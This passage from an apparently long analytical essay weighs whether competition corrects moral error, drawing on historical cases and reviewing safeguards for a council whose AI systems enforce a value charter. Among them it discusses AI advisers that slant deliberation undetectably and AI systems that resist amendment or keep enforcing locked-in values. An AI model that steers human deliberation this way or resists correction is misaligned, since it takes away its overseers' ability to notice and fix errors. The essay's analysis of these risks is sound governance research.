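Dai gives a similar account of morality, in which people compete for status by showing how good they are, and the competition exaggerates some accidental feature of their values. In China, the duty to care for one's parents became more and more demanding, until people admired a son or daughter who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. The first Ming emperor stopped official honors for such acts in 1394, but people went on doing them for centuries. Dai thinks each step felt like moral progress to the people involved.

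A critic of this account doubts that people go along as wholeheartedly as it implies. A dictator can force people to cheer at a parade even if they have doubts. If the critic is right, people might drop an extreme norm quickly once the pressure lifts, which would support Christiano's optimism about recovery.

A treaty among AI developers would not end competition for status. Members of the council might still try to look more compassionate than one another by proposing slightly stricter rules for the herders each time. None of them would suffer for being wrong, so they would face little pressure to choose accurate beliefs.

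### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson has since extended the idea to whole societies. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for the speed and the bends. He argues that cultures stay adapted, meaning able to survive and spread, if there are enough of them, bad ones die out, and neither their surroundings nor their customs change too fast. He compares the world of 1700 with today's in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

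| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities | One or two hundred nations, whose elites share a single culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed a community | Cultures hardly ever die |
| Surroundings | World economy doubled about every 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 years |
| Customs | Most people tried to change nothing | Activists, many of them young, set out to change them |

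In terms of the drift model, Hanson claims that the check has become weaker while the accidents have become larger. The claim covers only customs that individuals can't easily vary on their own. A firm can try a new accounting method and go bankrupt if it's bad, so technology and business still improve quickly. But nearly every country forbids people to sell a kidney, so the world learns little about whether allowing it would be better.

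Hanson draws on biology and business to explain why differences between cultures would matter so much even if people can still innovate within them. More of today's life descends from species in small, broken-up habitats, such as reefs and rivers, than from species in large ones, although a large species has more room to improve from within. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than those with a few big ones. He takes both comparisons to suggest that selection between groups does more than improvement inside them. They are only analogies, though, and cultures copy each other's habits all the time, which species can't do.

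*Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds a reason to expect values in particular to drift. Modern people prefer abstract goals to specific rituals because specific rules quickly go out of date. But abstract goals are harder to copy, since each person has to infer them from other people's behavior and does so slightly differently. These errors would cancel out if everyone learned from different examples, but many people learn from the same films and historical stories. The council faces the same tradeoff. "Suffering counts equally" would stay relevant longer than a list of permitted herding tools, but each new set of members would interpret it differently.

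### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main example is fertility. He thinks about half a dozen cultural trends have each lowered birth rates, and that together they produce a culture that doesn't replace its own members. He projects that world population and the economy will peak and shrink, and that innovation will then stop. Meanwhile, small religious groups that keep to themselves, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), have been doubling every twenty years. The Amish number about 400,000, and at that rate they would reach eight billion in a little under 300 years. Hanson calls his projection naive, but he still thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

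The link between population and innovation is the weakest step in Hanson's argument. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by Hanson's interviewer, notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, think universities and research institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson replied that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He also granted that sufficiently cheap AI could keep innovation going, but doubted it would arrive in time.

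Another objection is that "maladaptive" doesn't mean bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson's worries, such as the loss of liberality, make sense only to someone who already values what would be lost. He could therefore drop the theory of evolution and just say that illiberal groups are growing and that this is bad.

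Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive behavior disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs them to survive. That's true, but survival isn't enough. Hanson cares most about open intellectual inquiry, which he says the Amish and Haredim don't value, so a world they inherited would be well adapted but would lack what he most wants to keep. A reader of his post on abstraction pointed out that Europeans of 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and gay people living openly, and that we are glad their values didn't last.

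The theory implies a bleaker outcome for the council than Hanson forecasts. He expects a drifting culture to decline until a healthier one replaces it, as Christians replaced pagans in Rome. But AI systems could keep enforcing a charter even if the council's supporters had no children, so differences in birth rates, the last strong form of selection in Hanson's account, would put no pressure on the council.

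### The Mormon Church and plural marriage

To test this on history, we need some standard for better values, and our standard is a product of that history. So it's safest to give most weight to cases where the wrong is hard to dispute, such as enslaving people or killing them for their religion.

The Forethought essay's example of outside pressure, the Mormon Church's retreat from polygamy, is less clear-cut. Congress barred polygamists from voting and holding office in 1882. In 1887 it dissolved the church's legal corporation and ordered the government to seize much of its property, and the Supreme Court upheld this in May 1890. That September, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, wrote in his diary that he had to act "for the temporal salvation of the church". He then publicly advised Mormons against marriages that broke the law. Utah became a state in 1896.

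Behavior and belief changed more slowly than the official position. In *LDS Church Authority and New Plural Marriages, 1890–1904* (1985), the historian D. Michael Quinn documented that church leaders secretly kept approving plural marriages for more than a decade afterward. Some breakaway groups still practice plural marriage. Kathryn Daynes, in *More Wives Than One* (2001), found that it was already declining in the Utah town of Manti before the harshest laws, so federal pressure may have sped up a change that had already begun.

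The pressure rewarded conformity with the family customs of a much stronger majority. Many people would call the result an improvement, since plural marriage often joined teenage girls to much older men. But the 1887 law also took the vote from Utah's women, who had held it since 1870 and regained it only with statehood. Federal rules of 1883 punished Native Americans for holding the sun dance, one of their central religious ceremonies. The same government used its power against polygamy, women's votes and Native religion within a few years. Shulman's clue about persuasion therefore applies to force too, and we can't judge whether a community's custom was wrong from the fact that the community gave way.

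### Divided Europe and unified empires

Dai's claim about the Enlightenment resembles a view that several economic historians have developed in detail. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), argues that Europe before the Industrial Revolution had many rival states but one community of scholars who wrote to each other across borders. A thinker in trouble with his ruler could move and keep his readers. Descartes spent most of his working life in the Dutch Republic, and John Locke fled there in 1683. In China, anyone who wanted to become an official had to pass examinations based on an approved reading of the Confucian classics.

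In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that lasting rivalry among Europe's states pushed rulers to bargain with merchants and parliaments and to adopt useful inventions. Rome once ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later empire came close. Scheidel examines the moments when another empire might have formed, such as the reigns of Charlemagne and the Habsburg emperor Charles V, and concludes that one was never likely.

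In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest part of China was about as well off as England until late in the eighteenth century, and that Britain pulled ahead because of its coal and its access to American land. If so, a unified empire had not held China back very much. Eighteenth-century India was divided among rival states and did not industrialize. Song China was one of the most inventive societies of its time, but it can be used to argue for or against the importance of competition, because it was a large centralized state with dangerous neighbors to the north.

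If Mokyr and Scheidel are right about growth and science, competition improved beliefs about the things it tested, such as guns, ships and taxes. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), describes European politics as a tournament in which rulers spent huge shares of their revenue on war and kept getting better at it. It is much harder to argue that competition improved how people treated each other.

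Rivalry between states could reward tolerance. When Louis XIV withdrew the legal protection of French Protestants in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia invited them in because he wanted skilled settlers. The economist Erik Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, found that textile workshops in the Prussian towns where they settled were more productive a century later. Yet the loss to France was too small to change its policy for a hundred years. France remained a great power, and its Protestants did not regain a legal status until 1787.

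Competition between churches may also have made people crueler and worsened the error of prosecuting witches. Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ (2018), in *Witch Trials*, studied records of more than 43,000 people whom European courts tried for witchcraft. They found that trials were most intense where Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for the same population. They argue that each church prosecuted witches to advertise its power to protect people from the devil. Historians have offered other explanations, including bad harvests and weak courts, and churches may have competed hardest in places that were unstable for other reasons.

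The Atlantic slave trade is stronger evidence. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships, according to David Eltis and David Richardson's *Atlas of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (2010). Portugal, Britain, France, the Netherlands and others fought over the trade because plantation colonies brought in money, and a country that stayed out left the profits to its enemies. The accurate beliefs that competition rewards, such as those behind better maps and ships, helped the slave traders too.

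### Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, is about as close as a large state has come to Dai's scenario. The government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and limited foreign trade to a few closely watched channels. After 1638 the country had no major war for more than two centuries, which was long enough for the effects to appear if reasoning decays without rivals.

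Tokugawa Japan mostly didn't decay. Ronald Dore, in *Education in Tokugawa Japan* (1965), estimated that by the end of the period roughly 40 percent of boys and 10 percent of girls were getting some schooling outside the home. Later historians have found large differences between regions but not a general decline. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku watched the dissection of an executed criminal and compared the body with a Dutch anatomy book. He saw that the Dutch drawings were right and the Chinese texts he had learned from were wrong, and three years later he and his colleagues published a Japanese translation of the Dutch book. The Dutch were no military threat to him, but he did need an outside source to compare with the Chinese texts and the freedom to check it.

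Military technology is a better case for Dai. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had nothing that could stop them. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes Japan as having chosen to abandon firearms, but David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that many farmers kept guns to protect their crops from animals. Peace made better guns unnecessary, so nobody developed them. Japan lost military strength as a result, but it's debatable whether this was a moral loss at all.

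The record on values is mixed. Japan's Tokugawa government banned Christianity in 1614, killed thousands of believers, and required people to register with Buddhist temples for the rest of the period, long after Christians had stopped posing any danger to it. Japan lifted the ban only in 1873, after Western governments objected, so pressure from rivals ended a persecution that two and a half centuries of security had not.

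The shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi tried something surprisingly close to the chair's project. From the 1680s, he issued a long series of edicts on compassion for living things, which protected dogs above all. Officials punished people for harming animals, sometimes with death, and townspeople had to pay for kennels that held tens of thousands of dogs. Beatrice Bodart-Bailey, in *The Dog Shogun* (2006), defends him in part, noting that the edicts also protected abandoned children and sick travelers, and that many of the hostile accounts came from samurai who resented limits on their violence. Nobody in Japan could overrule him, and the laws on animals lasted until he died in 1709 and his successor repealed most of them. A charter that AI systems enforce forever wouldn't have the check that his death provided.

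Ordinary people also changed their minds. Fabian Drixler's *Mabiki* (2013) describes eastern Japan, where many eighteenth-century parents raised only two or three children, killed other newborns, and considered this responsible. Local lords, alarmed by shrinking villages, campaigned against the practice and paid people to raise more children. During the nineteenth century, more and more parents raised every child. The lords wanted taxpayers, so their motives were partly competitive, but much of the argument was about whether a newborn counted as a full human being.

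After 1868, Japan competed intensely with the Western powers. It ended the legal status of its outcast groups in 1871 and dropped the ban on Christianity, but it also conscripted an army, took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. Competition rewarded Japan for looking and fighting like a great power, which at the time meant having colonies as well as a civil code.

Japan under the shogunate still had internal rivals. About 260 lords governed their own domains and watched each other closely, and two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Choshu, led the overthrow of the shogunate. Someone who agrees with Dai could argue that these lords kept Japan's standards up.

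### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's abolition of its slave trade suggests that competition is not the main source of better values. Parliament voted for it in 1807, during a war with Napoleon, when British ships carried more enslaved people than those of almost any other country.

Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because the plantations were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade and the colonies it supplied were still growing. Most historians now accept that abolition was costly. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the campaign against the Atlantic trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 British people died in it. They attribute the campaign to a religious movement that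 held the balance of power in Parliament at the right moments.

Rivalry still mattered in less direct ways. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), argues that defeat in the American War of Independence made antislavery attractive because it offered the British a way to recover their moral reputation. The abolitionists also used the war with France. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen drafted a bill that stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign and conquered colonies. Ministers presented it as a measure against the enemy, and leading abolitionists kept fairly quiet while it passed. The act ended a large part of the slave trade, which made full abolition easier the next year. This was agenda control in a good cause, and it worked the same way as the chair's reordering of the charter.

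Military pressure is an unreliable source of good values, as France's abolition of slavery shows. In 1793, after a huge slave revolt in the colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, a French revolutionary official freed the enslaved population, largely because he needed soldiers against Britain and Spain. Paris extended the decision to all French colonies in 1794. Military rivalry gave France a reason to support emancipation while it needed the fighters, but in 1802, during a temporary peace with Britain, Napoleon restored slavery where he could. Saint-Domingue escaped only because its people fought his army and won.

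Britain's new policy then spread partly by force. The British paid Spain and Portugal to limit their slave trade, searched foreign ships, and in 1850 attacked slave ships in Brazilian harbors, after which Brazil closed its trade. Dai's mechanism, in which powerful societies spread their norms, operated here. But Britain's strength came from its navy and its economy, and a strong country with the opposite conviction could have spread slavery by the same means, as several had.

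Security may even have helped. After the victory at Trafalgar in 1805, Britain had little to fear at sea, so it could adopt a policy that its competitors hadn't. A country fighting for survival would have found that policy harder to sustain. This suggests that less competition can provide the slack for such policies. A council without rivals would have a great deal of slack, and could use it to benefit the herders, the animals, or neither.

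### Why the cases can't settle it

In each of these cases, competition rewarded something other than good values, though good values sometimes accompanied what it rewarded. This makes Christiano's view that competition is a weak safeguard more plausible than the idea that rivals reliably correct moral errors. It does little to settle his dispute with Dai about the size of the loss, because nobody can say how the same societies would have developed with more or fewer rivals.

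Comparing Europe's many states with a unified China can't isolate the effect of political division. European states copied each other's armies, laws and churches, so they don't count as dozens of independent trials. Europe also differed from China in geography, religion, and distance from the horse-riding armies of the steppe, and any of these may have caused both its political division and the outcomes attributed to that division. Scheidel reasons carefully about how this one history might have gone differently, but he can't test his alternatives.

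Historians also chose these cases because they are striking. We remember Britain's abolition of the slave trade because it was unusual, but nobody has collected the cases in which a secure state quietly became kinder or crueler over three generations. If a more brutal culture had won, its historians might now consider abolition a mistake that rivals failed to correct.

Studying more societies helps explain their strength more than their values, because moral beliefs leave less evidence. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity*, used a database of several hundred past societies and found that farming and military technology, such as cavalry and iron weapons, best predicted the growth of large states. In 2019, another team using the same database reported in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies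 had become large. They retracted the paper in 2021, after critics showed that the result depended on treating missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that they were absent.

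## Proposed replacements for the check that rivals gave

We can't learn from history how much a council would lose by having no rivals, but a cautious council could still look for substitutes. Philosophers, AI researchers and AI companies have suggested several. A substitute that exposes path dependence may do nothing about steering or drift, and each one gives power to the people who run it.

### Reflecting in parallel

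The council could ask several groups to work on the same charter separately and then compare the results. If the groups that start with the principle cut off the herders, and the groups that start with the herders don't, the order probably made the difference.

Two groups are too few to show whether order matters. Suppose changing the order raises a group's chance of voting to cut off the herders from 25 to 75 percent, which can happen when a majority vote magnifies a modest effect on individuals. Two groups, one for each order, will reach the same verdict three times in eight, and the council would then wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter. With ten groups for each order, typically two or three groups in one set would vote to cut off the herders, and seven or eight in the other. Twenty groups of people are expensive, but an AI panel can debate the same agenda thousands of times.

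Parallel groups also help with drift. If five groups start from the same charter and revise it for centuries without contact, random changes will affect each charter differently, and the differences between the charters will show roughly how much drift to expect. In the simple model without a check, one charter typically drifts 10s in 100 revisions, and the average of five drifts about 4.5s. After a long separation the groups may not trust each other, and Christiano suggests they could share detailed records of their history or join new communities built for the purpose.

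Agreement between groups means much less if they share an influence. Suppose five groups each decide how many more years the AI systems should help the herders, and all five use the same AI adviser. With a fair adviser they would settle on about 20 years. A slanted adviser takes 12 years off every group's answer, so they would still agree, but on about 8 years.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average | Largest gap |
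|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair adviser | 19 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 4 |
| Slanted adviser | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The council sees only one of these rows, and it can't tell from the numbers which one it is looking at. If a group's answer is the sum of a fair answer m, the adviser's slant a, and the group's own accident e, then the difference between the first two groups is:

(m + a + e₁) − (m + a + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

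The slant cancels out of every comparison, so the council would report eight years, give or take two. Adding 500 more groups would make it more confident in that number but wouldn't correct the error.

Suppose instead that groups 4 and 5 use a fair adviser from another developer. Groups 1 to 3 answer 7, 9 and 8, and groups 4 and 5 answer 18 and 22. The gap shows that the advisers disagree, but not which one is slanted. Comparing the groups still wouldn't reveal a slant that both advisers share, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that long conversations moved models from several developers towards relativism. A group with no AI adviser would be a useful comparison if the council can still find people who haven't relied on the same systems for years.

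An incumbent could also run a hundred groups and publish only the results of the five that agree with her. To prevent this, the council would have to announce the number of groups, their agendas and their advisers before the groups start.

### Competing to be good places to live

Because decoupling would protect even communities that reason terribly, Christiano suggests keeping competition in areas where it does little harm. States could compete to be great places to live, which he considers much better than fighting wars, and people could show their opinion of a state by moving.

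Suppose the council's territory splits into five self-governing ones. If one loses 3 percent of its people to the others every year, its population halves in about 23 years. This creates pressure to correct any error that makes residents unhappy, whether it came from an unlucky agenda, a scheming chair or slow changes in wording.

The pressure is much weaker for the herders. If they are half a percent of the population, the territory loses few residents even if all of them leave. The animals can't leave at all. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that much moral progress came from mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. People also move for jobs and sunshine, so a rich territory could be cruel and still attract residents.

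Emigration can make the remaining community worse. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organization declines, the first to leave are often the people who care most about its quality and would have been its most effective critics. If everyone who sympathizes with the herders emigrates, the people who stay will agree with each other more, and discussion may then push them further in the same direction.

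A government that is losing people can also close the border, as East Germany did in 1961 by building the Berlin Wall. An authority stronger than all five territories would have to keep the borders open, and it would probably also decide which kinds of competition are safe. Moving wouldn't help anyone if that authority made all five territories run AI systems on the same charter.

Christiano also describes a check that needs no real competitors. A careful deliberator would look for choices that would make her lose to others "in the wild", and then think hard about whether she endorses them anyway. The council could have its AI systems simulate a rival and list every policy the rival would exploit. This would expose false beliefs about crop yields. The list might also include the help for the herders as a waste of resources, but the members could review that item and decide to keep helping.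 A real rival would have exploited the policy whether or not they had good reasons for it.

The members could also ignore the list. Christiano fears that most people aren't careful enough to keep themselves honest, and he considers restricting their choices until they show more competence. Somebody would then have to judge when they are competent.

### Limits on binding commitments

Christiano thinks the main risk from easily avoided mistakes in deliberation is that people will lock in a mediocre view. AI makes lock-in easier, because a system can keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has changed her mind or died. He leans towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. The council might, for example, give every clause an expiry date, require two votes ten years apart before any irreversible step, and forbid its AI systems to resist amendments.

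Such limits matter because they keep recovery possible. If communities that went wrong could never recover, a 10 percent chance of going wrong each century would leave about 35 percent of communities sound after ten centuries and 12 percent after twenty.

The US Constitution contained a bad commitment with an expiry date. It barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed it. Without the date, supporters of the trade could have kept the clause for much longer.

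The harm from waiting depends heavily on the question. Christiano guesses that delaying the settlement of space loses about a billionth of its value per year, so a thousand years of extra thought would lose about a millionth. That is worth accepting if the council is deciding who should own distant galaxies. But if the herders' animals suffer terribly, a ten-year waiting period means ten more years of suffering.

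Repealing a clause also doesn't undo its effects. If the AI systems stop helping the herders and most families sell their animals, a council that reverses the decision thirty years later may find few people who still know how to herd. So the limits would have to cover a decision's likely consequences as well as its wording.

The main objection is that someone must enforce the limits. If the council can repeal them by an ordinary vote, a council that wants to freeze its values will repeal them first. If nobody can repeal them, they are themselves a binding commitment. An enforcer strong enough to stop the council from freezing the charter could also block almost any policy by ruling that its effects are irreversible.

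The limits also do little to make anyone use the freedom they protect. A later council can hear the two items in the other order, but it may not think to, and a chair can steer each revision in turn. The charter can drift as before, though a council that notices the drift can still reverse it.

### Rules for the process

One way the council could take some decisions away from the chair is to draw the order of business by lot. When Ines, Jonas and Kofi vote on their three statements, the last statement determines whose opinions become the charter. With a random order, each of them has a one-in-three chance of getting their way, and the herders keep their help two times in three. Nobody has steered the result, but it still depends on the path, which is now random.

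A chair who writes the items can also affect the draw. Suppose she adds a reworded version of p, the statement that an animal's suffering counts as much as a person's. The committee will cut off the herders if it has accepted a version of p and a version of q before r comes up. The extra version of p raises the chance of this from 33 to 42 percent, and restating q as well raises it to 53 percent. Removing duplicates would stop her, but someone has to judge which statements mean the same thing.

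Choosing the members by lot prevents the chair from picking her friends, and it works better for large councils. If 30 percent of the public want to cut off the herders, a random council of eleven will have a majority in favor about 8 percent of the time, and a random council of a hundred almost never will. But if the herders are half a percent of the population, about 61 percent of random councils of a hundred will contain no herder. Organizers who want a fair discussion can partly make up for this with balanced briefings and trained moderators, which have a fairly good record.

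Rotating the organizers makes patient steering much harder. If a different organizer runs each revision, and each pushes as hard as the incumbent in the drift model but for her own cause, the pushes mostly cancel. After 100 revisions they typically add up to about s, compared with 10s for the incumbent. The ordinary accidents remain, so the charter still drifts. Rotation achieves much less if one office appoints all the organizers, or if each newcomer depends on the same permanent staff and AI systems.

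The council could also publish the instructions it gives its AI advisers. OpenAI has made a related promise about its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products.

That promise covers only deliberate bias, and a slant from training wouldn't appear in any instruction. A published instruction can also look harmless and still have an effect. Telling models they were tax accountants shifted their views about nature, and few readers would have objected to that sentence. Publication mainly helps by letting outsiders with access to the model compare the adviser's answers with and without each instruction.

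### Public input into the values of AI systems

The people who live with AI systems could help write the systems' values. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, tried this with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, its constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region.

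The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. They then sorted the participants into two groups of people who voted alike, and scored each statement s by its support in both groups:

score(s) = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose group 1 contains two-thirds of the participants. If 95 percent of group 1 and 75 percent of group 2 agree with a statement, 88 percent of all participants support it. But it scores only 0.71, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so it is excluded.

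*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, since a statement scores zero if no one in one of the groups agrees with it. But it protects only a minority large enough to influence a group's average. If herders were half a percent of the population, the sample would contain about five of them, and their votes would hardly affect either score.

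The formula would probably also leave the herders out of the constitution. If 95 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 2 want the AI systems to go on helping them, that statement scores 0.38. The opposite statement can score at most 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03. Neither would be included, so the developer's default would apply.

The final constitution and Anthropic's own each contained 95 distinct ideas, and about half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's version did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test.

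Huang and colleagues disclose the choices they had to make themselves. They wrote 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. They removed the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution can't give a model the means to do that. They chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's list. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, which is the difficulty with the herders.

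The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's commercial models. According to the Claude 3 model card (2024), Anthropic added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 sensitive prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. One of OpenAI's models also ranked the answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. This may overstate their agreement with the Spec itself, because the model's earlier training included data on human preferences. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

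Most of the disagreement concerned political, sexual and graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a clarification that allows political content written for a broad audience. Participants had supported allowing more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first, citing the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and postponed the second.

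On political content, OpenAI reasonably argued that someone who ranks single answers isn't considering what would happen if millions of voters received messages written just for them. But the company can reject good advice in the same way. It also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It says that changes become less likely the higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules with the most authority. In 2026, OpenAI described a process in which any employee can propose a change and a group from across the company approves the final text.

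Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later published the reasons behind these rankings in *CoVal*. The collection contains about 15,000 criteria that the researchers or participants wrote for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps no more than four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full collection includes one criterion for avoiding moral or religious commentary and another for including the relevant Islamic context. The short version includes a criterion for a neutral tone but none for the Islamic context.

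Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the participants' dominant views. In a follow-up study with 982 people, both versions were right a little over 60 percent of the time when predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. This kind of accuracy test therefore can't show that a minority's criterion has disappeared.

Public input has since grown in some ways, but companies still make the decisions. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor who was one of the reviewers, said that Anthropic doesn't claim that the document comes from the people it governs. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal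 think tank, said that Claude doesn't always follow it.

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears, and 64 percent said they feared job losses from AI. According to Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions*, the company has promised to report publicly on what it does about people's questions. Such a survey can influence a company's priorities, but it doesn't let respondents vote on a clause.

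Other proposals would give the public real power. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* suggests that 100 randomly selected Americans choose a small set of constitutions, and that a developer should have to adopt one of them to get federal contracts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Such bodies would be much harder to ignore than a survey. But their power would also give people a reason to try to control them, as Shapiro warned about citizens' juries. In the first proposal, the easiest way to do that might be to write the constitutions that the participants choose from.

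Regular public input could pull a drifting charter back towards public opinion. But people who have consulted AI systems all their lives may have absorbed the systems' values. They would then approve the drift, and the developer could truthfully report that the public agrees with the charter.

### Several powers that trade

People could try to prevent any single body from ever holding all the power, instead of improving a single council. Groups with different values would keep their own resources and bargain with each other.

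This would preserve some of the benefits of a rival charter. Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI models in September 2026 that rejects the idea of AI welfare, while Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain", as the Harvard Gazette reports. Anyone who compares the two can see that the question is open, whereas if only one existed, its answer might look like common sense.

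Groups that disagree about values can still make deals that both consider improvements, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call moral trade. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary values could keep the Milky Way, and a minority who want as much wellbeing as possible could have the other reachable galaxies. People who care about animals could pay the herders to keep their animals for milk and wool instead of slaughtering them, without anyone having to settle whether killing animals is wrong.

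Trade achieves less when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups may agree that worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship. Either would probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than with the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore expect little from trade between groups that always want more resources and each have one very specific use for them.

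The terms of a deal also depend on when the groups make it and on what happens if they don't agree. People of modest means may be content with a comfortable life and leave the galaxies to others, but once they are extremely rich, they may want galaxies too. Since a known winner has little reason to be generous, Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could avoid learning who is winning until they have agreed.

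His stranger suggestion is that Alice, after winning, could simulate how Bob would have treated her if he had won. If such simulations are good enough, she can't be sure she isn't in one that Bob is running to decide how to treat her, so she has a reason to treat him well.

Moral trade conflicts with limits on binding commitments. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad" contracts possible, so that groups can trade without trusting each other. But a contract that nobody can cancel also locks in its signers' values, perhaps before they have thought them through. The groups might allow permanent deals about ownership but forbid permanent promises about how owners use their shares. They would then have little power to stop an owner who used her share for cruelty.

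Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, the world is probably worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. If one unit of resources used to make something terrible cancels the good from 100 units used well, then carrying out threats with 1 percent of all resources is enough to cancel the value of the other 99 percent.

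People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would be stable. They say they haven't studied the problem closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on it because spreading the idea might cause more threats. A power that could suppress every threat might also be able to rule alone.

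Even without threats, several powers can agree on something terrible, as the European states that competed for the slave trade did. The herders would have few resources to trade with. If the powers decided common questions by majority vote, they could ban herding.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Path dependence | Steering | Drift | What it misses | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
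| Parallel reflection | Reveals it if groups use different orders | Reveals a slant that affects only some groups | Averages out separate accidents | Errors that all groups share | Whoever assigns the advisers and publishes the results |
| Safe competition | Corrects results that drive people away | Same | Pulls back changes that hurt residents | Harm to those who can't leave or are few | Whoever controls the borders |
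| Limits on commitments | Allows a second attempt | Makes the result easier to reverse | Keeps a return possible | Lasting effects of decisions that the council can repeal | The enforcer |
| Process rules | Leave the path to luck | Strong against a single chair | Rotation weakens a steady push | Prejudices that members share | Authors of the agenda and permanent staff |
| Public input | Little effect | Limits the developer only if the input binds it | Helps if public opinion stays independent of AI | Conflicts between principles | The developer, or authors of the options |
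| Several powers that trade | Makes different results visible | Stops one group from steering everyone | Each group can compare itself with others | Threats, and groups with nothing to trade | The strongest power, or a coalition |

A council could combine several of these proposals. For example, public notice of the AI advisers' instructions would make parallel reflection more informative, and rotating the people who assign the advisers would make the assignment process harder to capture. But adding public input to parallel groups wouldn't remove a bias that the public and the groups had all learned from the same AI system.

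### Do the procedures fix values?

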